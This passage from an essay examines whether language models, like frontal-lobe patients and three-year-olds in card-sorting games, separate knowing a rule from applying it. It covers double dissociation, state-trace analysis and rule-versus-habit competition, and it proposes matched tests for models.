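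The two mismatches don't establish a double dissociation, because they come from different groups doing different tasks. Frontal patients reportedly state rules they don't apply, but they were sorting cards by colour, shape or number. Reber's students applied rules they couldn't state, but they were judging strings of letters. To compare the groups, researchers would have to test both on stating and applying the same rule. The results for language models have the same problem. Some models defined a haiku and then misjudged one, while different models, doing a different task, predicted labels from 48 artificial rules they couldn't state.

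### A network with no part for either task

Even a proper double dissociation can occur without a separate component for each task, as David Plaut showed with an artificial neural network in *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995). Some brain-injured patients read concrete words better than abstract ones, and others do the reverse, which suggests that the brain handles the two kinds of word in different places. Plaut trained a single network to read both kinds.

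The concrete words had more features of meaning than the abstract ones, so they relied more on the network's recurrent connections, which feed activity back to refine a rough first result, and less on the feed-forward connections that produce it. When Plaut damaged the feed-forward connections, the network mainly lost abstract words. When he damaged the recurrent connections, it mainly lost concrete ones. Every word used both sets of connections, and no part of the network was reserved for either kind.

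Other modellers have objected that this network does have two parts with different jobs, and that a fully uniform network would not produce genuine double dissociations. The dissociation did reveal a real division in the network, but it was between making a first guess and cleaning it up. A researcher who saw only the reading errors would have looked for a store of concrete words instead. A language model that loses the ability to state a rule after one kind of damage, and the ability to apply it after another, might likewise be divided in a way unrelated to knowledge and control.

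Chater makes a similar point. A blister in one place on the hand can spoil a javelin throw but not a shot-put, and a blister in another place can do the opposite, even though the hand has no separate parts for the two events. In *Double Dissociation and Isolable Cognitive Processes*, researchers damaged a simple electrical system piece by piece and concluded that double dissociations in such a system will typically not reveal its modules.

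Chance can also produce the pattern. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes a network with a single route and a single mechanism in which apparent double dissociations were only the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose researchers randomly damage 200 copies of a network and test each on two equally hard tasks, and the gap between the two scores is normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 10 points. About five copies will do at least 20 points worse on the first task, and about five will do at least 20 points worse on the second. Picking one copy from each group would give an apparent double dissociation. Comparing stating with applying across dozens of models and concepts carries the same risk, and retesting the extreme cases on new items would show how much of the pattern was due to chance.

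### What one variable cannot explain

John Dunn and Kim Kirsner asked in 1988, and again in *What can we infer from double dissociations?* (2003), which results would be impossible if performance on two tasks depended on a single hidden variable. Very few results would be. Suppose a model states a rule correctly 90 per cent of the time in two conditions, but applies it correctly 50 per cent of the time in one and 90 per cent in the other. The hidden variable might be how strongly the network represents the rule. If stating reaches its ceiling at a moderate strength and applying only at a high one, a single increase in strength would improve applying and leave stating unchanged.

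These conditions are harder to explain:

| Condition | Stating right | Applying right |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If a stronger rule helps with both tasks, the scores for stating the rule imply that it is stronger in A, but the scores for applying it imply that it is stronger in B, which is a contradiction. This pattern is a numerical version of Shallice's double dissociation.

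A single variable could still explain both rows if it helped one task and hurt the other, for instance if a model had to divide a fixed amount of effort between describing the rule and using it. A third condition can rule this out. Suppose that in condition C the model states the rule correctly 95 per cent of the time and applies it correctly 80 per cent of the time. As accuracy at stating rises from 70 to 90 to 95 per cent, accuracy at applying falls from 70 to 50 per cent and then rises to 80. A single variable that always helps applying, or always hurts it, can't produce a fall followed by a rise. This pattern is called a reversed association, and Kadlec and van Rooij describe it as a stronger version of the double dissociation and as sufficient to infer at least two processes.

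The usual way to look for separate pathways is to plot the score for stating the rule against the score for applying it in every condition. If all the points fit on one curve that only rises or only falls, a single process is enough to explain them. *State-trace analysis* examines this method with an artificial network.

Liu and colleagues' small Qwen model showed a reversed association. Training it only to state rules made it much better at stating them and worse at predicting labels, whereas training it on both tasks made it nearly perfect at both. No single quantity, such as how well the model had learned the rules, could produce this pattern.

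But two variables aren't necessarily two pathways. In Qwen's case, they may just be how much practice the model had at each kind of answer. The variables can also be features of the task. Suppose condition A has a clearly worded rule and a strong competing habit, while B has a vaguer rule and almost no competing habit. In A, the model will usually state the rule correctly but apply it only half the time, because the habit gets in the way. In B, it will be somewhat unsure of the rule, but nothing else will interfere when it applies it. Clarity and habit are two variables, but both could act on the same components of the network. Developmental psychologists have studied a very similar case in young children.

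### Children who point to the right pile and use the other

In a 1996 study by Philip Zelazo, Douglas Frye and Tanja Rapus, three-year-olds played a card-sorting game. In one version, a red truck marks one pile and a blue flower marks the other, and the child gets cards that match one pile by colour and the other by shape, such as a blue truck. The child first sorts by colour, so the blue truck goes with the blue flower. Then the experimenter says they are now playing the shape game, in which trucks go with the truck and flowers with the flower.

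Most three-year-olds keep sorting by colour after the game switches to shape. But when the experimenter asks where the trucks go in the shape game, they "correctly point to the red truck" (Blackwell, 2009), and then put the next blue truck with the blue flower. The result is the same if shape comes first and colour second. Most children can switch by age four or five.

The game avoids several doubts raised by the Wisconsin test. The children don't have to discover the rule, because the experimenter announces it, and they don't have to remember it for long, because the experimenter usually repeats it before each card. An earlier study, *Age-related asynchrony of knowledge and action*, also found little sign that forgetting caused the errors. Children of about two years and eight months sorted things into categories, such as things found inside a house and things found outside. They did better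 on questions that tested their knowledge of the categories than on the sorting, and a memory aid did not improve their sorting. The groups had only twelve children each.

### Asking a harder question

In 2001 Yuko Munakata and Benjamin Yerys pointed out that the question was easier than the sort. "Where do the trucks go in the shape game?" mentions only shape, but a blue truck also has a colour, which prompts the old response. When they asked questions that mentioned both, such as "Where do the blue trucks go in the shape game?", the children did much worse, and the gap between their answers and their sorting largely disappeared. The same thing happened in a game with voices, in which children first judge whether a speaker is happy or sad by the words and then by the tone.

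A defender of separate pathways could reply that the harder question is no longer about the rule itself. The child has to apply the rule to a particular card and say the result instead of placing the card. A child who gets both the question and the sorting wrong may still know the general rule, "trucks go with the truck". I think this is partly right, because a gap remains between stating a rule in general and using it on a difficult case. But that gap is not between speaking and acting, because the children made errors in both.

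### A weak rule against a strong habit

Munakata's explanation is that a rule can be strong enough for one purpose and too weak for another. If, for example, a child holds the new shape rule with a strength of 0.6, and sorting by colour has left a habit with a strength of 0.8, the child will still sort by colour because the habit is stronger.

| What the child has to do | Pull towards the red truck | Pull towards the blue flower | Result |
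|---|---|---|---|
| Say where the trucks go in the shape game | 0.6 | 0 | Right |
| Sort a blue truck | 0.6 | 0.8 | Wrong |
| Say where the blue trucks go in the shape game | 0.6 | 0.8 | Wrong |

The child knows the rule but breaks it, even though the same two numbers determine all three responses. If the rule's strength rises to 0.9, all three are correct. The words "blue trucks" may also trigger the habit less strongly than a picture does. If the pull from the words were only 0.5, the child would answer the harder question correctly and still misplace the card, so what the child says and does could differ without separate pathways.

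In 2002, J. Bruce Morton and Munakata built a network that behaves this way. It holds the current rule as sustained activity in units that represent the prefrontal cortex, and it stores habits as stronger connections between card features and piles. Each sort by colour strengthens the colour connections. When the connections that sustain the current rule are weak, as in a young child, the network answers the simple questions correctly but keeps sorting by the old rule. Strengthening those connections makes it switch. Munakata (2003), in *The development of flexibility and the prefrontal cortex*, likewise describes perseveration, and the success that eventually replaces it, as the outcome of a competition.

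This network has two mechanisms, one for holding a rule in mind and one for habit. But answering a question and sorting a card both use both mechanisms, so they do not separate knowledge from control. O'Reilly, Noelle and colleagues (2002) applied similar principles to sorting after frontal damage. Their model reproduced a double dissociation between damage to the underside of the frontal lobes and damage to the upper outer part. Both areas biased the rest of the system towards what the task required, but they worked on different content.

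Explaining behavior by the strength of a rule risks being circular if the only evidence that the rule is weak is that the child breaks it. Response times provide a separate measure. Blackwell reports that children who switched answered the simple questions faster than children who didn't, even on questions that both groups got right, and that general speed did not account for the difference.

Zelazo, Muller and colleagues (2003), in *The development of executive function in early childhood*, argue instead that children become able to formulate and use more complex rules. A three-year-old can use "trucks here, flowers there" and "blue here, red there", but not the higher rule that selects between them according to the game. On this account, the simple question is easy because it needs only one pair of rules. The account has more difficulty explaining why putting colour and shape on separate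 parts of the card helps young children to switch, since both games remain. Buss et al. (2018) note that young children can switch in some versions of the game. They also describe brain recordings in which children who switched had a strong frontal response and children who failed had a significantly weaker one. This difference of degree would fit either account.

Neither account explains the opposite mismatch, in which a model labels strings correctly but describes the rule wrongly. In the toy case, a rule too weak for the child to name would also be too weak to overcome the habit. The model must be doing something else, perhaps labeling strings by their similarity to earlier examples, a method that has no short description in words.

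### Which tests of language models match the conflict

Munakata and Yerys's objection applies to most comparisons between what a model states and what it does. The question about the rule should include the same pull toward a wrong answer as the task.

| Test | What the model states | Is the tempting wrong answer present when it states it? |
|---|---|---|
| Haiku and other concepts (Mancoridis and colleagues) | A general definition | No |
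| Lengths of rivers (Lehmann and colleagues) | One river's length at a time | No, because no second name competes |
| Adding in base 9 (Wu and colleagues) | The number after 18, for example | Partly, because the base-10 habit suggests 19 |
| Walls in a grid (Okcu and colleagues) | Whether one direction is blocked | Partly, because the map is the same but the question singles out one cell |
| Bandit buttons (Schmied and colleagues) | Scores for all the buttons at the current step | Yes |

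The bandit test comes closest, and its result resembles the children's. In the printed game, Gemma's statements were correct until it had to name the button with the highest score, which meant choosing between the tempting button and the correct ones. From then on, both its statements and its action were wrong. Competition between a rule and a habit would produce this pattern, but disconnected pathways for words and action would not.

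One printed example isn't enough to tell how often that happened. In Rao and colleagues' logic chains, Claude's last written step was right and only the final answer was wrong. Nothing in those problems obviously favored answering False, so competition between a stated rule and a habit is a poor explanation of those errors.

The digit example could be turned into a matched test. A researcher would show the model many strings that begin with a digit and are True, tell it that the rule is now "contains a digit", and put three prompts to separate copies of the conversation:

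- What makes a string True?
- Does the current rule make "lamp river 7 stone goat" True?
- Label "lamp river 7 stone goat".

Either view could explain a mismatch between the general question and the label, so the more useful comparison is between the second and third prompts, which present the same string and the same pull toward the habit. If a rule and a habit compete in one system, the model should fail both prompts about equally often, and adding more early examples should make it worse at both. If stating and applying the rule have separate pathways, the model could keep answering the second prompt correctly while its labels got worse. Mentioning "the current rule" may itself strengthen the rule's influence, so the labelling prompt should mention it too.

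Researchers can also measure strength more directly in a model than in a child, by reading the probability the model gives each answer. A model that gives "contains a digit" a probability of 0.55 and one that gives it 0.99 both state the rule correctly. If competition is the explanation, the first model should break the rule more often.

### Models beside patients

The children help to place the other two groups, since they have no injury and yet behave like the patients.

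| | Frontal patients | Three-year-olds | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | Damage to part of the brain | None, but the brain is immature | None |
| Who states and who applies | One continuing person | One continuing child, moments apart | Often two separate runs, sometimes a single answer |
| What competes with the right rule | The rule that earned "right" until just now | The rule of the previous game | Usually a tendency from training, sometimes a rule that recent feedback confirmed |
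| Does the right rule stay in view? | Seldom, since the patient usually has to infer and remember it | The experimenter repeats it | Yes, if it is in the prompt or earlier in the same answer |
| How researchers counted the mismatch | Clinical remarks, with no published share for the current rule | Questions and sorts from the same children | Hundreds of cases, often with a question easier than the task |

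Models most resemble the patients when they sort cards in one long conversation. In its three stuck runs, GPT-4o kept making errors that followed a recently rewarded rule despite feedback against it, as patients do. Structure supplied by someone else also helped in both cases. Announcing each change of rule improved the patients' sorting, and a template that made Claude write out each lookup removed its errors on seven-step chains.

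The evidence for separate pathways is weakest when the model states and applies the rule in separate prompts, because the second prompt doesn't include the model's answer to the first. Gemma's errors, by contrast, are in one respect a purer mismatch between knowledge and control than most patients' errors, since the formula and the scores were still in its context.

The kind of competition also differs. Ten correct sorts by colour give a patient a good reason to expect colour again. Gemma's preference for buttons it had already tried did not come from recent feedback that rewarded ignoring the others. It probably came from training, and the model brings it to every game. A researcher can remove a patient's recent habit by starting a new test, but would have to retrain the model or change the prompt to remove Gemma's preference.

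The largest difference between the patients and the models is the injury. Milner's patients sorted worse after surgeons had removed a known piece of tissue, so their failures had an identifiable cause. A model that breaks its stated rule has had nothing removed, and its failure alone doesn't show where in the network to look. The term "split-brain" suggests a known cut, but Zhang inferred the division from the model's behaviour and a map of sentences.

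Researchers could make the comparison fairer by disabling a different set of components in each copy of a network, then asking every copy to state and apply the same rules, with the conflict matched. Repeating any promising result on new rules would help rule out chance. The activation edits that researchers have tried so far mostly changed little or disrupted replies in general, and they were not designed to separate stating from applying. Evidence for two pathways would be one set of components whose loss impairs applying but not stating, and another whose loss does the reverse, on rules the researchers had not used to find those components.
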